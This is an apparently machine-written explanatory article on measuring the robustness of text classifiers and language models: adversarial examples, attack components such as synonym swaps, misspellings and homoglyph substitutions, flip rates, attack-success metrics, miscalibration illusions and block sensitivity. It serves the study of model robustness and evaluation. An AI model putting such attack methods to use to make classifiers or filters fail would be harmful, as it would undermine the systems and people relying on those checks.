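# Measuring the robustness of language models to altered text: sensitivity, perceptibility and naturalness

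## Adversarial text and the parts of a robustness test

The robustness of a language model is how well its output stays correct when someone alters the input in ways that should not matter. Researchers have studied it mostly in text classifiers, which give a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review and "sport" or "business" for a news story. A classifier usually also returns a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that label.

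To judge a classifier, its makers run it on a test set, texts that played no part in its training, and compare its labels with those that people gave the same texts. Three common scores come out of this comparison, and *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, defines them with the help of a spam filter. Accuracy is the share of all emails that the filter labels correctly. Precision is the share of the emails it labels spam that really are spam. Recall is the share of the real spam that it labels spam. In symbols, with tp for spam that the filter caught, fn for spam that it let through, fp for good mail that it wrongly marked as spam and tn for good mail that it passed:

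accuracy = (tp + tn) / (tp + tn + fp + fn)
precision = tp / (tp + fp)
recall = tp / (tp + fn)

All three concern the test texts as they stand, whereas a robustness test replaces them with other texts. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, give a general definition (NLP is natural language processing). If a model f is learned from pairs (x, y) of text and correct label drawn from a distribution D, its robust accuracy is the expected share of pairs (x′, y′) drawn from a different distribution D′ for which f(x′) = y′. The new distribution may arise naturally, as when a model is used on a dialect missing from its training data, or a researcher may create it by altering the test texts. Deliberately altered texts need the more careful definition, because whoever alters them also decides which alterations are fair.

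### The goal function and the constraints

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-word example. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers adapt to particular tasks, labelled the review sentence "Great character interaction" positive. An attack program replaced "Great" with "Gargantuan", and BERT labelled the new sentence negative.

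The exchange of words is a perturbation, which is a change to the characters, words or phrases of an input text. An adversarial example is a perturbed text that makes a model err while meeting stated constraints, such as keeping the original meaning. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples.

The literature disagrees about the constraints. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition and adopted a very broad one, which includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles something the model handles correctly. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), gives a narrower definition, x′ = x + η, where η is a small disturbance, f(x) = y is the correct label and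 f(x′) ≠ y. The addition comes from work on images, where a small number can be added to a pixel, which is not possible with a word such as "great". *Is BERT Really Robust?*, by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), replaces the sum with a threshold, requiring that F(x′) ≠ F(x) and that Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim scores the similarity of the two texts. The paper's text also requires that people give x′ the same label as x, that it mean the same, and that it look natural and grammatical, but the formula represents all of these requirements with a single similarity score.

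Morris and colleagues took that score apart. Let F be the model, x a text that it labels correctly and x′ the perturbed version. The goal function G(F, x′) is true if the attack achieved its aim. Each constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) is true if the change respects one particular limit. Then x′ is a successful adversarial example just in case

G(F, x′) and C₁(x, x′) and … and Cₙ(x, x′) are all true.

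The model F appears only in G, so anyone can check G by running the model on x′. Running the model cannot show whether x′ meets any constraint C, because the constraints concern two texts and the people who read them.

The contents of G depend on the task. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With only two labels, as in the film reviews, the two kinds of attack are the same. Someone attacking a translation program may want every word of the translation to change. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which still describes language models as vulnerable to adversarial examples, extends the idea to systems that rank passages for a search query, where the attacker aims to place a passage near the top.

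### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and show an example of breaking each one, using the opening line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What must hold | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | x′ means the same as x | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | x′ is as grammatical as x | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
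| Overlap | x′ shares most of its characters with x | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | x′ appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The semantics constraint is usually also meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but it can fail to do so. If the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's day, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Overlap is the easiest of the four constraints to check automatically, since a program can count the edits that separate two strings. Non-suspicion is the hardest, because it depends on where the text appears. For example, a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

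An attack does not always have to meet all four constraints. Gilmer and colleagues, whose categories Morris and colleagues built on, wanted researchers to derive the constraints from what a plausible attacker has to achieve. In their example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter may crop the picture or film it off a television screen. Viewers notice the changes but do not mind, as long as they can follow the fight. Morris and colleagues' example for text is an illegally shared PDF, whose readers care only that the meaning survives. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar correct as well as preserve the meaning.

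"Gargantuan character interaction" replaces the adjective "great" with another adjective, so the grammar is sound, and the other two words are unchanged. Morris and colleagues list it as a breach of non-suspicion, presumably because hardly anyone would write it. It also seems open to a semantic objection, because "gargantuan" is a synonym of "great" only in the sense of size, and the reviewer meant praise. Because people can disagree about which constraint even a three-word example breaks, Morris and colleagues went on to collect human ratings and set thresholds on them.

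### Kinds of attack, and the search behind them

An attack also needs a set of possible edits and a way of choosing among them. In *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library of the same name, Morris, Lifland and colleagues therefore describe every attack by four components: the goal function, the constraints, the transformation (which edits are available) and the search method (how the attack picks edits to try on the model). They rebuilt 16 published attacks from these components. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same division and treats each attack as a search problem under constraints.

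Research on measurement repeatedly uses a handful of attacks. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, misspell words by editing their inner letters, as in "beuatiful". TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, substitutes synonyms and produced "Gargantuan". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) presents a genetic attack that also substitutes synonyms but finds combinations of them with an algorithm modelled on natural selection. Other attacks take their words from a masked language model, which fills in blanks in a sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses such a model to replace words or insert new ones. CLARE, from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), can also merge two neighbouring words into one.

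Separating the search method from the constraints has overturned at least one published comparison of attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher attack success rate (the share of correctly handled inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial example) for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods against BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences with identical constraints. Under TextFooler's own constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1 per cent. Under a stricter set, the figures were 12.0 and 10.6 per cent. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about eighty percentage points, compared with one to four for changing the search method. TextFooler's apparent lead had come from looser constraints rather than a better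 search. Its search did need far fewer queries to the model, averaging 77 under the looser constraints against 3,226 for the genetic search.

An adversarial example may exist even when a search fails to find one. If each of the N words in a sentence has k permitted synonyms, there are (k + 1)^N versions of the sentence, counting the original. For 20 words with eight synonyms each, that is about 12 billion billion versions, and no attack tries them all. Pruthi and colleagues therefore treat the robustness score from their own step-by-step search as an upper bound, since a more thorough search could only lower it. Work on certified robustness aims at a proof instead. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to guarantee that f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ that the permitted synonyms can produce. Such a guarantee removes the uncertainty of the search, but it doesn't establish whether the permitted synonyms were good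 ones.

### Why the definition for images fails for text

Adversarial examples came to language from computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a fast way to compute such changes. The best-known example made with that method, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. The usual constraint is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, or ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. The idea of an imperceptible change has lasted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes two pictures that seem identical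 to the human eye.

If ε is small enough, the new picture is close to the old one, it still shows a panda, and the viewer notices nothing wrong, so nobody has to check these things separately.

Text has no such number. Pixel values run along a scale, but words are discrete, so "great" cannot be changed by a tiny amount. One can represent words as lists of numbers, with words of similar use close together, and measure the distance between them. Alzantot and colleagues point out that the image definition still does not work for text, because swapping words for their near neighbours without regard to syntax produces sentences that look odd to a reader. Morris and colleagues make the more basic point that two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A reader comparing "Great character interaction" with "Gargantuan character interaction" can see which word changed. Pruthi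 and colleagues conclude that it is therefore unclear what should count as an adversarial example in text.

Some altered text, however, looks the same as the original to a reader. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" are different characters to a computer but look alike on most screens, and the TextAttack library includes substitutions of this sort. These substitutions exploit the way computers encode letters, so they cannot hide a change of wording.

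Small edits to text can also change its meaning. Zhang and colleagues observe that deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. For this reason, according to Wang and colleagues, attacks on text can typically make perceptible changes as long as they preserve the meaning.

The older vocabulary has nevertheless stayed in use. Garg and Ramakrishnan describe adversarial texts as indiscernible by humans, and *LBA* (2026), which presents a synonym attack, still requires them to be imperceptible. *LBA* treats a low share of altered words, high similarity of meaning and fluent sentences as signs of imperceptibility. These are reasonable goals, but none of them measures whether readers notice the changes. Whether a change is noticeable is also separate from whether it preserves meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan mention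 that a masked language model may turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad". The new sentence is fluent, differs by one word and would not arouse suspicion, but it means the opposite. The misspelling "beuatiful" is easy to notice, yet it leaves the meaning of the word unchanged.

A robustness test on text therefore has to measure three quantities, whereas the image definition used only ε. The first is the model's response, which includes its confidence as well as the label. When TextFooler changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", a BERT classifier went from positive at 99 per cent to negative at 100 per cent. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues, changing five words in a hostile review moved the classification from negative at 78.0 per cent to positive at only 59.8 per cent. An untargeted goal function returns "true" for both, although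 the second model had much lower confidence in its new label. The second quantity is the change in meaning, including whether people would still give the altered text its original label. The third is whether a reader notices that a word such as "gargantuan" is out of place, or that someone has tampered with the sentence.

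## What accuracy, precision, recall and error analysis leave out

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and gets 450 of each class right. Someone then rewords every review without changing its meaning. In each class, the classifier now mislabels 25 reviews that it had labeled correctly, and correctly labels 25 that it had mislabeled.

| Texts | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
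|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 positive | 425 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 500 negative | 425 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose a classifier has 450 true positives, 50 false negatives, 50 false positives and 450 true negatives both before and after its test texts are reworded. Its accuracy, precision and recall all stay at 0.90, even if 100 of its 1,000 answers have changed, 50 from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. All three scores are calculated from totals, where these changes cancel out.

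The flip rate compares the two answers to each text instead. It is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after a perturbation, whether or not the first label was right:

flip rate = (number of texts with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / N

Let L be the number of texts whose predicted label changes from right to wrong, G the number whose label changes from wrong to right, and W the number whose label changes from one wrong label to another. Accuracy changes by (G − L)/N, while the flip rate is (L + G + W)/N. With two labels W is always zero, and the flip rate in the example is 10 per cent. Computing the flip rate does not require the correct labels.

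Some papers define "flip" more narrowly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) leaves out W, and *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only L, which would give 5 per cent in the example.

### How often gains and losses cancel

Dutta and colleagues studied compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely or have some parts removed to make them cheaper to run. Their study changes the model rather than the texts, but the arithmetic is the same as in the example. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 per cent, while up to 13.6 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong.

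Compressing a model can turn enough wrong answers right to offset the right answers it turns wrong, even though the model usually has more right answers to lose and, on a question with four options, a changed wrong answer has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. The margin tends to be smaller for wrong answers, so they change more easily. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, on a large multiple-choice exam, the margin averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One compression scheme changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

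If a model's accuracy is a both before and after the texts are altered, the number of texts it newly gets right must equal the number it newly gets wrong. Only the share 1 − a that it got wrong at first can become right, so at most 2(1 − a) of the texts can have switched between right and wrong. That is 20 per cent for a model with 90 per cent accuracy, but only 2 per cent for one with 99 per cent. An unchanged score is therefore more reassuring for a nearly perfect model than for a middling one.

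Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, searched public records of 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, for gains and losses in correct answers that cancel out in the accuracy score. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. The median share of changed results among the 145 was 7.2 per cent. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong and exactly as many went from wrong to right, though Singh warns that such a balance arises more easily by chance on a small test.

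Changes in individual results can also cancel out when the model stays fixed and the wording changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models questions in their original wording and in several paraphrases, then compared each original result with the most common result over all the versions. On a sample of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2 per cent by both measures, although the result differed on 9.72 per cent of the problems. On a set of factual questions, one small model's results differed 23.12 per cent of the time with no change in accuracy. Answers to the factual questions could also be marked "not attempted", so some of those changes were between "not attempted" and incorrect.

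Flips also determine how much an unchanged accuracy proves. Singh calculates how many texts a tester needs to show that accuracy has stayed within a margin m, if it has not really changed:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of texts on which the model switches between right and wrong. The two constants allow a 5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that accuracy has stayed within the chosen margin, and an 80 per cent chance of confirming that it has when this is true. In the example d is 0.10, so it takes about 6,200 texts to show that accuracy has stayed within one percentage point. With 1,000 texts, the observed change of zero is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way.

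A flip rate needs its own checks. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), another study of compression, puts a confidence interval around each flip rate and reruns the uncompressed model with the texts in other orders and batches to count the flips that occur without compression. A flip rate also doesn't show whether a label changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong label to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5 per cent of their labels under the same kind of perturbation, but they lost 6 and 8 points of accuracy respectively. The paper concludes that Qwen more often moved from one wrong label to another. The same figures would also fit if Qwen had corrected more of its mistakes, and separate counts of L, G and W are needed to tell which happened.

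### Error analysis, CheckList and contrast sets

In an error analysis, someone reads the texts that a model got wrong and sorts them by cause, such as sarcasm or negation. This provides explanations that a score does not, but it covers only errors on texts already collected. In the example, the analyst reads the 100 errors but not the 50 correct answers that become wrong when the reviews are reworded. Half of the 100 errors also disappear after the rewording. If the analyst attributed one of those errors to sarcasm, the explanation is doubtful, because the reworded review is presumably just as sarcastic.

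The analyst could also read the correct answers with the smallest top margins, because those are the most likely to change. But the analyst would still have to alter the texts and run the model again to find out which ones change.

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues presented in 2020, is a method for testing language models systematically. The tester makes a grid of linguistic abilities, such as handling negation or names, and types of test. Some tests use simple sentences with an obvious label. Others alter a text in a way that should push the model's output in a known direction. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing one person's name with another, and counts any change of label as a failure. The failure rate on such a test is a flip rate, so labels that change from wrong to right do not offset those that change from right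 to wrong.

According to *Robust Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey of the field, CheckList revealed weaknesses even in models that had already been through internal testing, but it does not show how to fix them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) objects that many of the tests require a person to write sentences from scratch, which is slow and may leave much of the language untested. A tester also finds only the failures that the chosen tests provoke.

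Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year. Experts edit a test text by hand, usually just enough to change its correct label, for example by adding a few words that turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it labels every version correctly, so here too a gain on one text cannot make up for a loss on another. The method exposes models that rely on a superficial cue, because the edit often changes the correct label without removing the cue. But because most edits change the label, contrast sets mainly test whether a model changes its answer when it should. A model could do well on them and still change its answer when someone replaces a word with a synonym that doesn't affect the correct label.

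### Random noise in characters and words

Moradi and Samwald took a less laborious approach, using a program to alter existing test texts. They adapted four language models of the time (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo) to five tasks, and applied seven kinds of change to characters and seven to words. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for film reviews with at most one change each.

| Change to the review | RoBERTa | ELMo |
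|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| A letter inserted | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| A common misspelling | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| A word repeated | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| Verb tense changed | 88.6 | 82.9 |
| Words reordered | 77.5 | 65.9 |

RoBERTa led ELMo by more than six points on clean text, but not once there was a misspelling. Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo copes better with damaged words because it builds its representation of a word from characters. Averaged over the seven character changes, RoBERTa lost 18.4 points with one change per review and 21.9 with up to four, so the first change caused most of the loss. These figures are differences between totals, so with one change per review at least 18.4 per cent of the labels flipped, and possibly more.

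Twenty participants then judged whether the altered texts still made sense. They found 94 per cent of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning when the alterations were character changes, repeated words, or changes to the tense or number of verbs. When words were deleted, replaced with synonyms or reordered, or negations were added or removed, only 39 per cent of the texts were still meaningful and fitted their label, and 49 per cent no longer meant anything. Moradi and Samwald had therefore checked deletions, synonyms and negations by hand, keeping 200 texts for each dataset, but they did not check the reordered texts. Some of the models' loss in performance on reordered texts probably comes from sentences that people could not have labelled either.

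Newer models still lose accuracy to typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one letter in a tenth of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. On 100 questions from each set, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026, fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent, and from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent when it reasoned at length before answering. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5 to 70.6 per cent, and swapping neighbouring letters lowered it to 56.9 per cent. Inserting "um" or "you know" made almost no difference. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to typos breaking familiar words into unusual pieces.

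Other studies find much smaller losses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. The higher of two intensities altered about a tenth of the words for accents and typos and a twentieth for apostrophes, yet accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points. The two studies used different kinds of error and different tasks, but their treatment of numbers may matter more. Yu and colleagues protected numbers from editing, whereas Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers dominated the failures in mathematics. A mistyped number may change a problem's correct answer, in which case the model should not be marked wrong for missing the original one.

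Accuracy on clean text is also a poor guide to which model will be most accurate on altered text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8 per cent, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This comparison used a single random set of typos in 500 requests.

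### Scores computed under attack

Random typos test how well a model handles ordinary typing mistakes, while an attack searches for edits that make it fail. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) illustrates the difference, though with two different models. Random noise lowered one model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. A step-by-step search for harmful typos changed the other model's confident decisions with only a few edits.

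Researchers usually summarise an attack with three numbers. Suppose the classifier from the opening example again labels R = 900 of N = 1,000 texts correctly. An attack on those 900 texts changes the classifier's answer for S = 540 of them.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | S / R | 540 / 900 = 60 per cent |
| Accuracy under attack | (R − S) / N | 360 / 1,000 = 36 per cent |
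| Relative performance drop | 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy) | 1 − 0.36 / 0.90 = 60 per cent |

If the attack skips the texts that the model already got wrong, the attack success rate equals the relative drop, because 1 − ((R − S)/N) / (R/N) reduces to S/R. In that common case, the three measures contain no more information than clean accuracy and one count of successes.

Their definitions also differ enough between papers to make comparisons unreliable. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack success rate, which gives 40 per cent in the example rather than 36. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formula for the attack success rate that divides by zero for every text the model got wrong before the attack. Reading the formula as a ratio of two totals avoids the division by zero, but it counts the 100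 original errors as successful attacks, which raises the rate to 71 per cent.

*PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the relative drop because models and tasks start from such different levels that a loss in points may not be comparable. It can rank models differently from the loss in points. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning lost the most points to keyboard errors, 14.7, but that was 16 per cent of its clean score. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points, which was 21 per cent of a much lower score. The measure becomes erratic when it is computed for each text and then averaged. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700 per cent, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5 per cent, and that the measure is undefined when the score rises from zero.

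*Robust Natural Language Processing* shows how far the field relies on such scores. Three of the six robustness metrics the survey describes (attack success rate, error rate and classification accuracy) count right and wrong labels on altered texts. A fourth, diversity, concerns how varied the training examples are, but the survey notes that researchers understand it in terms of accuracy. The other two are fairness and the tightness of mathematical bounds on a model's output. In the survey's table of 42 papers, 30 are marked for accuracy, and 36 are marked for accuracy, success rate or error rate. The true total is slightly higher, because Jin and colleagues have no mark in these three columns, although they reported a success rate for TextFooler.

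All of these scores depend on the attack as well as the model. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) compared attacks on the same classifier of film reviews, under the same constraints. One attack succeeded 67.7 per cent of the time, with an average of 52 queries to the classifier. Another, which used a language model trained to write adversarial examples, succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time, with an average of 48 queries.

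An attack's measured success also depends on how many queries it may make. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) plots success against this query budget. TextFooler does well at first and then levels off, while the paper's own search overtakes it after a few hundred queries, so which attack looks stronger depends on the budget. A small budget can also make a defence look more effective. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, training a search model to resist crude manipulations seemed to help much more against attacks with a small budget than against those with a large one. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* found no established protocol for the number of queries and set no limit. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) also reports the average number of queries per successful attack, which at least indicates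 the effort required. Success also depends on the constraints, as the comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack showed.

The 540 successes in the example also count equally, whether they took a single synonym or a dozen edits and whether they read like ordinary reviews or gibberish. The 2022 survey raises the same objection to the attack success rate, which ignores nearly everything about the quality of the examples.

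### When distorted confidence looks like robustness

A low attack success rate may also mean that the attack failed to find edits that would have changed the model's prediction. Many attacks choose their edits by how much they lower the model's confidence. If replacing "great" lowers the probability of "positive" from 95 to 80 per cent, the attack keeps that edit and looks for another. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that this method fails if the model is almost equally confident about every text.

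They produced the effect on purpose. A classifier computes a raw score l for each label and turns the scores into probabilities, and a number T, the temperature, controls how far apart the probabilities lie:

P(label c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

A very small temperature T pushes the top probability towards 100 per cent, and a very large one makes all the labels almost equally probable. Neither changes which label is most probable, so the classifier labels every text as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. Yet when Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a film-review classifier, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82 to 54.35 per cent.

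The same thing can happen by accident. DDi-AT, a training method meant to improve robustness, produced a model with an average confidence of 99.97 per cent on clean reviews and an accuracy of 56.54 per cent under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales the updates during training. Adding this step alone to ordinary training raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22 per cent.

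Raina and colleagues test for the illusion by undoing the distortion before attacking. The tester takes labelled texts not used in training and finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the correct labels. The tester then attacks the rescaled model and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the original. With this correction, DDi-AT's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.54 to 18.36 per cent, almost the same as the undefended classifier's. The correction did not work on a model with artificially low confidence, whose accuracy went from 20.98 to 21.89 per cent. For such cases, Raina and colleagues search directly for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage, which lowered accuracy to 17.82 per cent. The search takes much longer, so they recommend the simpler correction as the minimum for any robustness evaluation.

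As a remedy, Raina and colleagues raise the temperature during training. This brings the probabilities of the labels closer together, and the model compensates by learning raw scores that lie further apart, which makes its label harder to change. With a training temperature of 200, and with the correction applied before every attack, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.79 to 26.83 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 88.56 to 87.55. Accuracy also rose by between 3 and 14 points under the three other attacks they tried. The eight-point gain under TextFooler is real, but it is about a fifth of what DDi-AT had appeared to offer. They ran these tests on BERT-type classifiers and left open how far the same illusion affects large generative models.

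## How many changes, and how small a change, alter a classifier's output

An attack success rate measures how often an attack finds a harmful edit, but not how near each text was to a different label. We can describe that nearness by counting the separate places where an edit would alter the output, or by measuring the smallest edit that alters it. The count comes from the theory of Boolean functions, where it is easiest to explain.

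### From flipped bits to replaced words

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits, written here as 1 and −1, and returns a single bit. Its sensitivity at a string x is the number of bits that change the output when someone flips them one at a time:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

A function that copies the first bit has sensitivity 1 at every string, because only flipping that bit changes the output. The parity function returns 1 if the string contains an even number of −1s, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Flipping any bit changes the output, so parity has the maximum sensitivity, n, at every string. Reading only part of a string isn't enough to determine its parity, because any unread bit could change the answer.

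Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, extended the idea to functions that label texts. A bit has one alternative and a word has thousands, so they replaced the count of flips with a variance. Let P be a set of positions in a text x, and let X be a random text that agrees with x everywhere outside P. The subset sensitivity is

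s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X))

where f gives a score between −1 (surely negative) and 1 (surely positive). For a single bit that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the variance is 0 if the output stays the same and 1 if it flips. Adding the variances for all n positions therefore gives the original count.

The variance depends on how likely each replacement is. "Boring" could replace "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", but hardly any reviewer would call a film boring, witty and seductive. Hahn and colleagues wanted such unlikely reviews to count for little, so they drew ten replacements for each set P from XLNet, a language model that can fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. Another model, RoBERTa, scored each completed review.

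For "gorgeous", XLNet proposed words such as "brilliant", "charming" and "shocking", and RoBERTa scored every version +1, so the subset sensitivity is 0. The word "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" gave a different result:

| Replacement | Times drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bleak | 1 | −1 |
| small | 1 | −1 |
| accurate | 2 | −0.2 |
| sexy | 1 | 0.13 |
| true | 1 | 0.5 |
| beautiful | 1 | 0.9 |
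| funny | 2 | 1 |
| honest | 1 | 1 |

The ten scores have a mean of 0.213 and their squares have a mean of 0.616, so the variance is 0.616 − 0.213² = 0.57. The paper gives 0.58, presumably because the printed scores are rounded.

Single words can hide a text's sensitivity. Replacing any one adjective in the "gorgeous" review leaves two others that keep the replacement favourable, while replacing the whole phrase can make the review hostile. Block sensitivity allows for this by dividing the text into non-overlapping sets of positions, adding up their subset sensitivities, and taking the division that gives the largest total:

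bs(f, x) = max over all divisions P₁, …, P_k of Σ s(f, x, P_i)

A score between −1 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, so each set adds at most 1 to the total. The "gorgeous" review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, from a single set whose replacement turned the text into "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". The "painfully funny" review has a block sensitivity of 1.88, from three separate sets. XLNet could make it negative by rewriting the opening, changing "funny" to "bleak", or changing "behavior" to "movies".

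A text of n words has 2ⁿ sets of positions, too many to try unless the text is short. Hahn and colleagues tried only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of larger chunks, at most 8n + 256 sets, so their figures are lower bounds on block sensitivity. On 20 short reviews, they also tried every set. The average block sensitivity was 1.35 with the restricted sets and 1.59 with every set, and the order of the reviews was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.95.

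### A measure of how hard a task is

Hahn and colleagues proposed block sensitivity as a measure of task difficulty. They use f for the correct labelling, which RoBERTa only approximates. A task has high sensitivity if small changes in many different places would change the right answer.

They proved that simple classifiers cannot represent very sensitive functions. Suppose a classifier looks at k neighbouring words at a time, turns each group into a vector of length at most C, averages the vectors, and passes the average through a function whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input. Then, however long the text is,

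bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

Because the classifier averages over the words, changing a share q of them changes the average by at most an amount proportional to q, and the variance of the output by at most an amount proportional to q². The shares in any division of the text add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, and the total cannot grow with the length of the text as it can for the parity function.

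Across 15 tasks, estimated sensitivity followed the bound's prediction. It was mostly below three for sorting reviews and judging whether a sentence is subjective. Average sensitivity was highest for tasks designed to require reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another. In one example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that Jobs worked there. The models found five separate places where a change removed the implication. Hahn and colleagues then compared each task's sensitivity with how much a classifier improved on always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, but only −0.05 for RoBERTa.

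These estimates might have reflected RoBERTa's errors on odd sentences, so Hahn and colleagues had people label the sampled texts for 60 reviews and 30 pairs of passages. Sensitivity computed from the human labels correlated with RoBERTa's at 0.85 for the reviews and 0.91 for the pairs. Annotators judged that 11 to 18 per cent of the samples made no sense, depending on the task and on whether XLNet had received extra training on reviews. In a second experiment, 30 people rewrote texts to find as many separate places as they could where a change would alter the label. They found more such places in texts with higher estimated sensitivity, and more in the reasoning task than in the reviews.

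Applying the formula to a model under test changes the meaning of f. The variance then includes changes the model should make, such as calling the review negative once "funny" has become "bleak". It also doesn't depend on which label the model chose. A classifier that reversed all of RoBERTa's scores would have the same sensitivity but would be wrong almost every time.

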